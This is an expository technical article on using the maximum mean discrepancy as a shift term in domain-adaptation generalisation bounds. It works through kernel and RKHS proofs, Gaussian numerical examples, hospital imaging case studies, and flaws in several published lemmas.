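# Maximum mean discrepancy in generalisation bounds under distribution shift and mixed training data

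## Generalisation bounds, distribution shift and the maximum mean discrepancy

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error a trained model can make on new data. The classical bounds assume that the new data and the training data come from the same distribution. When they do not, the bound needs an extra term for the difference between the two distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in use since 2006, is one of many ways to measure that difference. It is a distance between probability distributions, computed from a similarity function called a kernel. Part of its appeal is that anyone with a sample from each distribution can estimate it without labels or a model of either density. Whether a bound that contains the MMD is small enough to be informative depends on the kernel, the model and how the labels relate to the inputs.

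### Training at some hospitals, using the model at another

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest radiographs from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on radiographs from a third, Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The model trained on data from both institutions reached 0.931 on new radiographs from those two and 0.815 on Indiana's. Such drops are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter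 of them by 0.1 AUC or more.

The training data come from the source distribution, $S$, and people test or use the model on data from the target distribution, $T$. A loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model is its expected loss under a given distribution, so a model $h$ has a source risk $R_S(h)$ and a target risk $R_T(h)$. The training error, which is the average loss on the training sample, is an estimate of the source risk that is usually too low.

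The pooled training set is a sample from a mixture, a distribution that draws from several component distributions with fixed weights. About 73% of the radiographs came from the NIH and 27% from Mount Sinai. The risk under a mixture is the weighted average of the component risks, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The pooled AUC, however, can fall outside the range of the component AUCs. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's radiographs alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital, ignoring the radiograph, already gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Much of the apparent drop at Indiana is therefore due to the inflated pooled AUC.

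Bounds for mixed training data start from a weighted average of the risks on the source domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for instance, bounds the target risk by this average plus a distance between the target domain and a mixture of the source domains with the same weights.

Most of the theory also needs an assumption about labels. Under covariate shift, the inputs follow different distributions in source and target, but each label has the same probability given the input. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imaging model from Hospital A whose developers update it with data from Hospital B, where new scanners produce different-looking images of the same disease. Real data often fit the assumption badly. In the pneumonia study, human curators labelled the Indiana radiographs while two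 different language-processing systems labelled the others, so the same image might have received a different label depending on where it was taken.

Under covariate shift, a fixed model's expected loss at each input x is the same function g(x) in source and target. The source and target risks are then averages of g over two input distributions, so a distance built from differences between averages suits the problem.

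### The usual form of a bound under shift

With many variations, bounds for this setting look like

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \text{training error} \;+\; \text{sampling term} \;+\; \text{shift term} \;+\; \lambda .$$

The sampling term accounts for having finite samples. It typically shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, and because samples can be unrepresentative, the inequality holds only with a chosen probability, say 95%. The MMD serves as the shift term, which measures how far apart source and target are. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source risk and target risk that any one model in the class achieves. If no model does well at both hospitals, bringing their images closer together need not help.

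*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the bound with the MMD as the shift term and the true source risk in place of the training error. For a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, its sampling terms total about 0.07 at 95% confidence, which is tolerable. λ is more of a problem because computing it requires labels from the target, and someone with enough of those could measure the target risk directly.

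The survey tabulates which published bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. Nearly all the bounds in the MMD's family do. The only formal exception is a 2012 result by Zhang and colleagues, but its shift term compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so estimating it also requires target labels. More recent work changes the terms of the bounds without removing the difficulty. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) replaces λ with the gap between the lowest losses achievable on source and on target, which no choice of learning algorithm can reduce. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) bases a forecasting system on an MMD bound, with an earlier window of a time series as the source and the current window as the target.

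A bound is called vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out, such as a bound of 1 or more on a loss that always lies between 0 and 1.

### From kernel to MMD

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. It must also be positive definite: for any points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any real weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the sum $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i,x_j)$ is never negative. The commonest example is the Gaussian kernel,

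$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ is the bandwidth, the distance over which two inputs still count as similar. The largest value of a kernel, written κ, is 1 here.

Fixing one argument of the Gaussian kernel at x gives k(x, ·), a bump centred on x. Weighted sums of such bumps, and the limits of those sums, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The squared norm of a function $\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$ is the sum in the previous paragraph. A rapidly varying function needs large weights of alternating sign, so it has a larger norm than a slowly varying one. The inner product on this space has the reproducing property $\langle f, k(x,\cdot)\rangle = f(x)$, so a function can be evaluated at a point by taking an inner product. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) defines an RKHS more abstractly, as a space of functions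 in which evaluation at each point is continuous, and states that every positive definite kernel has exactly one.

Averaging the kernel functions $k(x,\cdot)$ over a distribution P gives the mean embedding of P, $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,\cdot)$ with X drawn from P. This is a point in the RKHS that represents the whole distribution. The reproducing property carries over to averages, so $\langle f,\mu_P\rangle = \mathbb{E} f(X)$ for every f in the space.

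The MMD between S and T is the distance between their mean embeddings, $\lVert \mu_S-\mu_T\rVert$. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses an equivalent definition that explains the name: the largest difference between the average of f under S and its average under T, over all f in the RKHS with norm at most 1. The two definitions agree because this difference equals $\langle f,\mu_S-\mu_T\rangle$, which is largest when f is the unit vector in the direction of $\mu_S-\mu_T$. This maximising f is called the witness function. It is positive where S has more mass than T, after smoothing by the kernel, and negative where S has less.

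Expanding the squared distance gives the formula that makes the MMD computable:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y').$$

X and X′ are independent draws from S, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from T. The squared MMD is the average similarity within S plus the average similarity within T, minus twice the average similarity between S and T.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. With k(x, y) = xy, the mean embedding keeps only the mean of a distribution, and the MMD is the absolute difference between the two means. With k(x, y) = (1 + xy)², the embedding keeps only the mean and the variance. For example, a variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard normal variable. All three expectations in the formula therefore equal 2, and the squared MMD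 is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, even though one distribution is discrete and the other is continuous.

A characteristic kernel always gives different distributions different mean embeddings, so the MMD is zero only when S and T are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) offers the intuition that the MMD with such a kernel stands in for a comparison of all the moments at once, whereas the polynomial kernel above compares only moments up to the second.

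Gretton and colleagues prove that two distributions S and T on a compact set are the same if their MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero. When the MMD is zero, every function in the Gaussian RKHS has the same average under S as under T. For any continuous function f on the set and any ε > 0, the RKHS contains a function u that stays within ε of f everywhere. Since the averages of u are equal, the averages of f differ by at most 2ε. This holds for every ε, so the averages of f are equal too. Two distributions that give every bounded continuous function the same average are the same distribution, which completes the proof. Fukumizu and colleagues extended the result for Gaussian kernels from compact sets to all of Euclidean space.

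### Integral probability metrics

The second description of the MMD makes it an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between a function's average under S and its average under T, over all functions in a chosen class. Total variation uses all functions with values between 0 and 1, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to the same event. The Wasserstein distance uses all functions whose slope is at most 1, and equals the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The MMD uses the functions in an RKHS with norm at most 1.

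A larger function class gives a safer bound but a larger shift term, and chest radiographs show how large that term can get. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise where an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The probability that this network labels an image as NIH therefore differs by about 0.999 between the two institutions, so the total variation between them is at least that large. A bound that used total variation as its shift term would be vacuous for practically any pneumonia model. Yet the AUC of the network trained at Mount Sinai alone fell only from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images, so most of the differences that distinguish the two hospitals do limited damage to the model's performance.

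The MMD can be small even when total variation is close to 1, because the class of functions it uses excludes those that switch abruptly between one hospital's images and the other's. But the MMD limits the difference in risk only if the model's loss function is in that class or near it.

### Two pairs of Gaussians

Let S be the normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, let T be N(m, 1), and use a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. The difference between two independent draws is itself normal with variance 2, and a short integration gives 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for the average similarity within S, the same within T, and $0.577\,e^{-m^2/6}$ between them. Hence

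$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\left(1-e^{-m^2/6}\right).$$

For T = N(1, 1), the similarity between the distributions is 0.489, the squared MMD is 0.177 and the MMD is about 0.42. For T = N(3, 1), the similarity falls to 0.129 and the MMD rises to about 0.95.

| Target | MMD | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1 |
| N(3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 3 |
| N(10, 1) | 1.07 | 1.00 | 10 |

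Once the two distributions barely overlap, the MMD and total variation stop growing as the target moves further away, while the Wasserstein distance keeps increasing.

Suppose these MMD values are used in a bound for a classifier with a training error of 0.05, a sampling term of 0.03, a λ of 0.02 and a loss function of norm 1, so that the shift term equals the MMD. For the target N(1, 1), the bound is 0.52, which is not vacuous but is higher than the expected error of 0.5 from choosing between two labels by coin toss. For N(3, 1), the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous. Because the shift term is the MMD multiplied by the norm of the loss function, a norm of 2 would raise the first bound to 0.94.

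The value 0.42 depends on the kernel's bandwidth as well as on the two distributions. With a bandwidth of 0.1 the MMD between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) is 0.18, and with a bandwidth of 10 it is 0.10. The MMD goes to zero at both extremes because a very narrow kernel assigns almost no similarity to nearly all pairs of points, and a very wide one assigns nearly the same similarity to all of them. Choosing a bandwidth that makes the MMD small does not by itself improve a bound, because the norm of the loss function also changes with the kernel.

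### From two-sample tests to domain adaptation

The MMD began as a tool for the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two unknown distributions differ, given a sample from each. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) built on slightly earlier work led by Borgwardt, and a long article in 2012 consolidated the theory. One of the first uses was to check whether two biological datasets were similar enough to pool, which is close to the question a hospital faces when it uses a model trained elsewhere.

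A worst-case guarantee can make an MMD test too conservative to detect a real difference. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-activity measurements from healthy and tumour tissue, with 25 samples and 12,600 measurements per sample. The test missed the difference in about 1% of trials when its threshold came from the limiting distribution of the MMD estimate, and in every trial when the threshold came from a worst-case bound that holds for any distributions and any sample size.

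Domain adaptation, the study of training on one distribution for use on another, adopted the MMD soon after it was introduced. Redko and colleagues list methods from 2006, 2008 and 2009 that reduce it, whereas the MMD bound in their survey dates from 2015. More recently, hospital data have been used with the MMD in its original use as a two-sample test. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used it to monitor a model that predicts deaths in hospital, with records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The study found that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the reverse. The MMD from S to T equals the MMD from T to S, so with a fixed kernel on the raw records it could not have detected this asymmetry. Subasri and colleagues applied it to the outputs of a classifier trained on the source hospitals, and that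 classifier changes when source and target are swapped.

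## How the MMD enters a bound: the proofs

Under covariate shift, the source and target risks of a model are averages of its loss function g over two input distributions. To bound the target risk, we need to limit how much this average can change when the distribution changes. *Variations on the Expectation Due to Changes in the Probability Measure* studies such changes in general. If g belongs to the RKHS, the MMD gives a limit in a few lines of proof. Much of the work in the published proofs is determining when g belongs to the RKHS and what to add to the bound when it does not.

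### The central inequality

Suppose g lies in the RKHS of the kernel k. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)-R_S(h) &= \mathbb{E}_T\,g-\mathbb{E}_S\,g\\
&= \langle g,\mu_T\rangle-\langle g,\mu_S\rangle\\
&= \langle g,\mu_T-\mu_S\rangle\\
&\le \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert \;=\; \lVert g\rVert\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(S,T).
\end{aligned}$$

The top line uses covariate shift. If the labels depended on the inputs differently in source and target, the two averages would be of different functions and the argument would fail. The next line uses the reproducing property for averages, and the line after that uses linearity. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Exchanging S and T gives the same bound on R_S(h) − R_T(h), so the two risks differ by at most this amount.

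The argument is deterministic, so the inequality holds for every model at once, including one chosen after looking at the source data. The bound becomes probabilistic only when samples replace the distributions.

Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality when g points in the same direction as μ_T − μ_S, so that losses are high exactly where the target has more mass than the source, after smoothing by the kernel. If g is orthogonal to μ_T − μ_S, the two risks are equal however large the MMD is. The bound is therefore a worst case over the direction of the loss function g, for a given norm.

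The norm itself can be large. By the reproducing property, g(x) = ⟨g, k(x, ·)⟩, which is at most ‖g‖√κ, so with a Gaussian kernel a loss that reaches 4 somewhere has a norm of at least 4. The norm also depends on how quickly g changes. For two inputs a distance d apart, the Gaussian kernel gives

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert k(x,\cdot)-k(x',\cdot)\rVert \;=\; \lVert g\rVert\sqrt{2-2e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}} \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert\,\frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

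A loss that rises from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a bandwidth therefore has a norm of at least 10, so its shift term is at least ten times the MMD.

Many papers drop this factor by assuming that the norm is at most 1. Redko and colleagues make this assumption about the loss function. *Multi-Source Co-adaptation for EEG-Based Emotion Recognition by Mining Correlation Information*, an applied paper, restates an earlier theorem that makes it about the models. Any loss can be divided by its norm to meet the assumption, but the bound then applies to the rescaled loss. If g has norm 10, the inequality for g/10 is R_T(h)/10 ≤ R_S(h)/10 + MMD, and multiplying by 10 gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 10 MMD. Adding the MMD between two datasets to an error rate without the norm factor therefore does not, in general, give an upper bound on the target error.

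A better proof could not remove the factor. Suppose that for some constant C the change in risk were at most C times the MMD for every pair of distributions S and T. The map from μ_T − μ_S to the change in risk would then be linear and bounded, and every bounded, real-valued linear map on a Hilbert space is an inner product with some element of the space. That element can differ from g only by an added constant, which cancels in the difference between two averages. So g plus some constant would be in the RKHS with norm at most C. Therefore, if no shifted copy of g is in the RKHS, then for every C there is a pair of distributions for which the change in risk is more than C times the MMD.

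### Squared loss needs the squared kernel

In *Nuclear Discrepancy for Active Learning*, Viering, Krijthe and Loog (2017) settled the question of membership for the squared loss. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. The source is the set of examples labelled so far, and the target is the whole pool from which the algorithm chooses.

They assume that the labels come from a function f, and that both f and the model h have norm at most Λ in the RKHS of a kernel k. The loss function is g(x) = (h(x) − f(x))². They prove that g lies in the RKHS of the squared kernel k(x, y)², with norm at most 4Λ².

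The reason is easiest to see with Gaussian bumps. Write z = h − f as a weighted sum of bumps, $z=\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$. Squaring it produces products of pairs of bumps, and the product of two Gaussian bumps centred at a and b is again a Gaussian bump, centred at their midpoint m:

$$e^{-(x-a)^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x-b)^2/2\sigma^2} \;=\; e^{-(a-b)^2/4\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x-m)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The new bump is narrower, with bandwidth σ/√2. The loss function is thus a sum of bumps of this width, so the MMD should use bandwidth σ/√2 when the model's kernel has bandwidth σ.

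The general proof works for any kernel and also yields the norm of g. By the reproducing property, z(x)² = ⟨z, k(x, ·)⟩². We define a kernel on functions, K(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩², which is positive definite because the square of a kernel is a kernel. Then z(x)² = K(z, k(x, ·)), so g is the kernel function of K centred on z. The squared norm of a kernel function is the kernel's value at its centre, K(z, z) = ‖z‖⁴, so the norm of g is at most ‖z‖². The triangle inequality gives ‖z‖ ≤ ‖h‖ + ‖f‖ ≤ 2Λ, so the norm of g is at most 4Λ². For two inputs x and y, K(k(x, ·), k(y, ·)) = k(x, y)², so computing the MMD requires only the inputs and the squared kernel.

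A linear model in one dimension gives a quick check. Let k(x, y) = xy, h(x) = wx and f(x) = vx, so that g(x) = (w − v)²x². The MMD for the kernel (xy)² is the absolute difference between the averages of x² under S and T. Multiplying it by the norm of g, which is (w − v)², gives exactly the size of the change in risk.

Few people choose the bandwidth this way. Viering's master's thesis, *Active Learning by Discrepancy Minimization* (2016), which preceded the paper, reports that people usually set it to the median distance between data points in two-sample testing and reuse the bandwidth of the model's kernel in domain adaptation. Viering and colleagues warn that the reused bandwidth may be too wide for g to lie in the RKHS. It is too wide even in the simplest case, where h − f is a single Gaussian bump of bandwidth 1 and $g(x)=e^{-x^2}$. The squared norm of g in the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel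 with bandwidth 1 would be 1 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 5/16 + …, but these terms shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite, so g is not in that RKHS.

The factor in front of the MMD depends on Λ. Viering and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which minimises the mean squared training error plus a penalty ρ‖h‖². Predicting 0 everywhere gives this objective a value of at most the square of the largest label. The minimiser's value is no higher, so its norm is at most the largest label divided by √ρ. With labels no larger than 1 and ρ = 0.01, this gives Λ = 10 and a factor of 400. The norm of the trained model may be much smaller than 10, and anyone can compute it after training. But nobody can compute the norm of f, because f is the unknown function that the model is supposed to learn.

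### The bound with numbers

In the earlier example, S = N(0, 1) and T = N(1, 1). If the model kernel has bandwidth 1 and Λ = 1, both h and f have values between −1 and 1, so the squared loss is between 0 and 4.

The squared kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2}$. Its average within each distribution is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, and its average between the two is $0.447\,e^{-1/5}\approx 0.366$. The squared MMD is 2 × (0.447 − 0.366) ≈ 0.162, so the MMD is about 0.40. Multiplying the MMD by 4Λ² = 4 gives a shift term of about 1.6.

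This is below the maximum loss of 4, so the bound is not vacuous if the source risk is small. But a guarantee of 1.6 is of no practical use, because a model that predicts 0 for every input needs no training data and never has a loss above 1 in this setting. The shift term decreases roughly in proportion to the distance between the means. It is about 0.5 for T = N(0.3, 1) and about 0.17 for T = N(0.1, 1).

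The MMD shift term of 1.6 is at most 50% larger than the smallest possible value. To see this, let the model h be a bump of height 1 centred at 1.75, and let the labelling function f be −h. Both have norm 1. The source risk is 0.83 and the target risk is 1.91, so the risk rises by 1.08. Any shift term that covers all models and labelling functions of norm at most 1 must therefore be at least 1.08.

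For models that fit the source data, however, the bound is loose. Moving both bumps to 3, where the source has little mass, lowers the source risk to 0.12. The target risk is then 0.61, while the bound is 0.12 + 1.61 = 1.73. The shift term is the same for a model that fits the source closely as for one that is wrong everywhere, because the proof does not use the fact that training has already ruled out most of the unfavourable loss functions.

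Viering and colleagues also compared the MMD with the discrepancy distance, which is the largest difference between source and target in how much two models of the class disagree. For linear models h(x) = w·x and labelling functions f(x) = v·x in several dimensions, the change in risk is

$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=(w-v)^{\top}M\,(w-v),\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_T\,xx^{\top}-\mathbb{E}_S\,xx^{\top}.$$

The discrepancy distance is 4Λ² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M. The MMD term is 4Λ² times the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.4, the discrepancy distance is 1.6Λ² and the MMD term is 2Λ². The MMD term is never smaller than the discrepancy distance, because the RKHS of the squared kernel contains many functions that are not the square of a difference between two models, and the MMD is a maximum over these functions too. The same relation holds for other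 kernels, so in the Gaussian example the discrepancy distance is between 1.08 and 1.61. However, a tighter bound does not always make a better training criterion. In the active-learning experiments of Viering and colleagues, choosing examples by the discrepancy distance usually gave worse models than choosing them by the MMD.

### When the loss jumps: the misfit term

Classification errors do not fit this scheme. For any kernel, the difference between two values of an RKHS function satisfies

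$$|g(x)-g(x')|\;\le\;\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')}.$$

If the kernel is continuous, the square root goes to zero as x′ approaches x, so every function in the RKHS is continuous. When the labels are a fixed function of the input, the 0–1 loss of a hard classifier, which outputs a label and no score, takes only the values 0 and 1. If the inputs form a connected region and the classifier is neither right everywhere nor wrong everywhere, this loss must jump somewhere, so it is not in the RKHS of any continuous kernel.

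Noisy labels help only a little. With noisy labels, g(x) is the probability of an error at x, and it is continuous at the decision boundary only if both labels are equally likely there. The best possible classifier meets this condition when the label probabilities vary continuously. However, its g usually has a kink at the boundary, so it is not in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel, which contains only infinitely differentiable functions.

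The remedy is to approximate g by a function that does lie in the RKHS. Let g̃ be an RKHS function of norm at most B, and split the change in risk into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_T g-\mathbb{E}_S g=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T(g-\tilde g)}_{\text{error on target}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\tilde g-\mathbb{E}_S\tilde g}_{\le\,B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S(\tilde g-g)}_{\text{error on source}}.$$

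The central inequality takes care of the middle part. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between g and g̃ at any input. Choosing the best g̃ gives

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)+\eta,\qquad \eta=2\min_{\lVert\tilde g\rVert\le B}\;\max_x\,|g(x)-\tilde g(x)|.$$

Viering and colleagues prove this for any loss function, with finite sets of examples in place of the distributions. Since the labelled examples are part of the pool, the maximum only has to run over the pool. Their printed formula for η mistakenly uses a single g̃ for every model in the class. No single function can equal the loss functions of all the models, so that formula would make η positive even for the squared loss, where they state that it is zero. Their proof that it is zero chooses g̃ separately for each model, as the formula above does.

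For a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, η is at least 1. This is because g̃ has nearly the same value just on either side of the jump, so it differs from g by at least 1/2 on one side, and the formula for η doubles that difference. The bound is then vacuous for every B and every pair of distributions, even when S and T are identical.

Restricting the maximum to a finite set of inputs avoids this, but B may then have to be large. Suppose the model is right on one example and wrong on another, and the two are a distance d apart. With a Gaussian kernel, g̃ can change by at most Bd/σ between them, so η is at least 1 − Bd/σ. If the closest such pair is a hundredth of a bandwidth apart, getting η below 0.1 requires a B of at least 90, and the shift term becomes at least 90 times the MMD. Collecting more data increases the required B, because close pairs become more common.

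In the thesis, Viering replaces the maximum in the misfit term with the sum of two averages of |g − g̃|, one over the target examples and one over the source examples. This sum can be small even when g jumps, provided that few examples lie near the jump. But computing it requires the labels of the whole pool, as λ does. If g̃ = 0, the MMD drops out, η equals R_S(h) + R_T(h), and the bound reduces to the circular statement R_T(h) ≤ 2R_S(h) + R_T(h), which is true of any model on any data. Viering and colleagues leave η out of the calculation in their experiments, arguing that they have tuned the kernel bandwidth and the penalty to keep it small.

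A common way around the 0–1 loss is to bound it by a smoother one. If the labels are −1 and 1 and the classifier outputs the sign of h, every error has a squared loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most the squared risk. The difficulty then moves from the loss to the labelling function, which itself jumps from −1 to 1. If an empty gap separates the two classes, some continuous f can match the labels on all the data, but it has to rise by 2 across the gap. For a Gaussian kernel and a gap one bandwidth wide, this requires Λ ≥ 2.25, and 4Λ² is then at least 20. For the two normal distributions above, the MMD of 0.40 would make the shift term at least 8, as a limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. (Those distributions have no gap between them, so the figure only indicates the size of the factor.)

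### Comparing with a third model: where λ comes from

Another approach uses an RKHS condition that does not involve the labelling function. It compares models only with other models, which adds the joint error λ to the bound. Redko and colleagues present it in their survey as a lemma and a theorem from Redko's 2015 work.

Let R_S(h, h′) be the expected loss between the predictions of two models, h and h′, on source inputs, and let R_T(h, h′) be the same on target inputs. The lemma, which involves no labels, applies the central inequality to this loss. If the loss between h and h′, as a function of the input, has norm at most 1 in the appropriate RKHS, then R_T(h, h′) ≤ R_S(h, h′) + MMD.

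Labels come in through the model h* that has the smallest sum of source risk and target risk. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, then

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h)&\le R_T(h,h^*)+R_T(h^*)\\
&\le R_S(h,h^*)+\mathrm{MMD}+R_T(h^*)\\
&\le R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)+\mathrm{MMD}+R_T(h^*)\\
&= R_S(h)+\mathrm{MMD}+\lambda .
\end{aligned}$$

The proof first replaces the target labels with h*, then uses the MMD to pass from the target distribution to the source, and finally replaces h* with the source labels. The first and last steps add the risks of h* on the target and the source, which sum to λ. The theorem then replaces the MMD with an estimate from samples and adds a correction for sampling error.

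This proof does not assume covariate shift. The labels may follow different rules in source and target, and any conflict between the rules is reflected in λ, since no single model can then do well under both. If covariate shift holds and the true labelling function belongs to the class of models, λ is zero and the bound reduces to the central inequality. The misfit term η is large when the loss function is too rough for the kernel, while λ is large when no model in the class suits both distributions. Impossibility results for domain adaptation show that no proof can remove λ in general.

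Taken literally, the lemma and the theorem cover very few pairs of models, because the lemma's conditions are hard to meet together. The loss must have the form |h(x) − h′(x)|^q, be convex and obey the triangle inequality. Convexity requires q ≥ 1 and the triangle inequality requires q ≤ 1, so only the absolute loss, q = 1, qualifies. With q = 2, for example, the loss between predictions of 0 and 2 is 4, but the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2, which violates the triangle inequality. The absolute loss |h − h′| is not smooth where the two models' predictions cross, so with a Gaussian kernel it is not in the RKHS unless one model's predictions are never below the other's.

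For the squared loss, a small change rescues the argument. The squared loss between two models does lie in the RKHS of the squared kernel, and although the squared risk does not obey the triangle inequality, its square root does. The same three steps give

$$\sqrt{R_T(h)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Big(\sqrt{R_S(h)}+\sqrt{R_S(h^*)}\Big)^2+4\Lambda^2\,\mathrm{MMD}}\;+\;\sqrt{R_T(h^*)}\,.$$

Suppose the source risk is 0.04, the shift term 4Λ²·MMD is 0.1, and h* has a risk of 0.01 on each distribution. Adding the terms as the theorem does gives 0.04 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.16, whereas the corrected inequality gives 0.29. In the corrected inequality, a small joint error raises the bound by much more than its own value because its square root enters the sum.

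### An earlier bound for squared loss

In *Scatter Component Analysis*, Ghifary, Balduzzi and colleagues (2015) published what was, to their knowledge, the first generalisation bound for domain adaptation that includes the MMD. Their algorithm searches for a representation in which source and target are close together and the classes are far apart. It measures closeness by "domain scatter", the average squared distance of the mean embeddings from their midpoint. For two distributions, this is a quarter of the squared MMD.

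Their plan was to start from a bound that Mansour and colleagues had already proved for the discrepancy distance, and to show that the MMD limits that distance. For models with norm at most 1 and values between −r and r, their lemma is

$$\text{discrepancy distance}\;\le\;8r\sqrt{\text{domain scatter}}\;=\;4r\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The factor 4r comes from writing the squared loss as a product, (h − h′)·(h − h′). One copy has values of at most 2r and the other has norm at most 2. If the norm of a product were at most the largest value of one function times the norm of the other, the loss function would have norm at most 4r. For models with small values, this would improve greatly on the factor of 4 from the squared kernel. With r = 1, the two bounds are close. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) and a kernel of bandwidth 1, the lemma gives 4 × 0.42 ≈ 1.7 and the squared kernel gives 1.6.

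The rule for products, however, does not hold. Ghifary and colleagues derive it by treating the RKHS of a universal kernel as the space of all continuous functions on a compact set. But universality guarantees only that RKHS functions can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely. Many continuous functions are still outside the RKHS, including the square of a single Gaussian bump, as the infinite sum above showed. This remains true when the inputs are restricted to an interval. When the loss function is outside the RKHS even after adding a constant, no fixed multiple of the MMD bounds the change in risk for every pair of distributions. So the lemma is false for some pairs with the Gaussian kernel, which they use in their experiments. It does hold with the MMD of the squared kernel and the factor 4 in place of 4r.

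Their theorem uses the lemma to bound the regret on the target, which is the target risk of a model minus the lowest target risk in the class. The bound is the sum of four terms: the training loss measured against the best source model, a sampling correction, the MMD term, and the source loss between the best source model and the best target model. The last term corresponds to λ, and it is small when those two models make nearly the same predictions on source inputs. The proof also uses the triangle inequality for the squared loss, so it too needs the square-root correction. Ghifary and colleagues do not recommend the result for practical use. They call it loose and pessimistic because it has to hold for all models and all distributions.

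### Comparing inputs and labels together

All of these bounds compare the input distributions and deal with the labels separately. Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, compare the joint distributions of inputs and labels instead. For a class of models and a loss ℓ, their distance is

$$D(S,T)=\sup_h\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_S\,\ell(h(x),y)-\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h(x),y)\,\big| ,$$

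the largest difference between source risk and target risk for any model in the class. With this definition, R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(S, T) needs no proof. There is no λ, no η and no assumption of covariate shift.

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues cover the case where a sample replaces the source distribution. They allow several sources with chosen weights, and the shift term is then the weighted average of the distances from each source to the target. One version of the sampling term depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its loss functions can match random signs. As the samples grow, the sampling term shrinks at the usual rate, provided that the class is not too rich, but the distance D does not shrink. In ordinary learning theory, enough data brings the training error as close to the risk as one likes. Here the theorems guarantee only that, in the limit,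 the gap between the training error and the target risk will not exceed D.

A version with the MMD follows from the central inequality if the kernel is defined on input-label pairs. If the loss, as a function of the pair (x, y), lies in the kernel's RKHS, the change in risk is at most the loss's RKHS norm times the MMD between the source and target joint distributions. Estimating this MMD requires labelled examples from both source and target.

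Zhang and colleagues also show how the joint distance relates to one that needs only inputs. Let f_S and f_T be the labelling functions of source and target. Adding and subtracting the target risk that h would have if f_S supplied the labels, they obtain

$$D(S,T)\;\le\;\text{discrepancy distance}\;+\;\sup_h\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h(x),f_T(x))-\mathbb{E}_T\,\ell(h(x),f_S(x))\,\big| ,$$

provided that f_S belongs to the class of models. The discrepancy distance depends on the inputs alone, and for the squared loss the MMD of the squared kernel can take its place. The other term measures the effect of the change in labelling, and under covariate shift it is zero.

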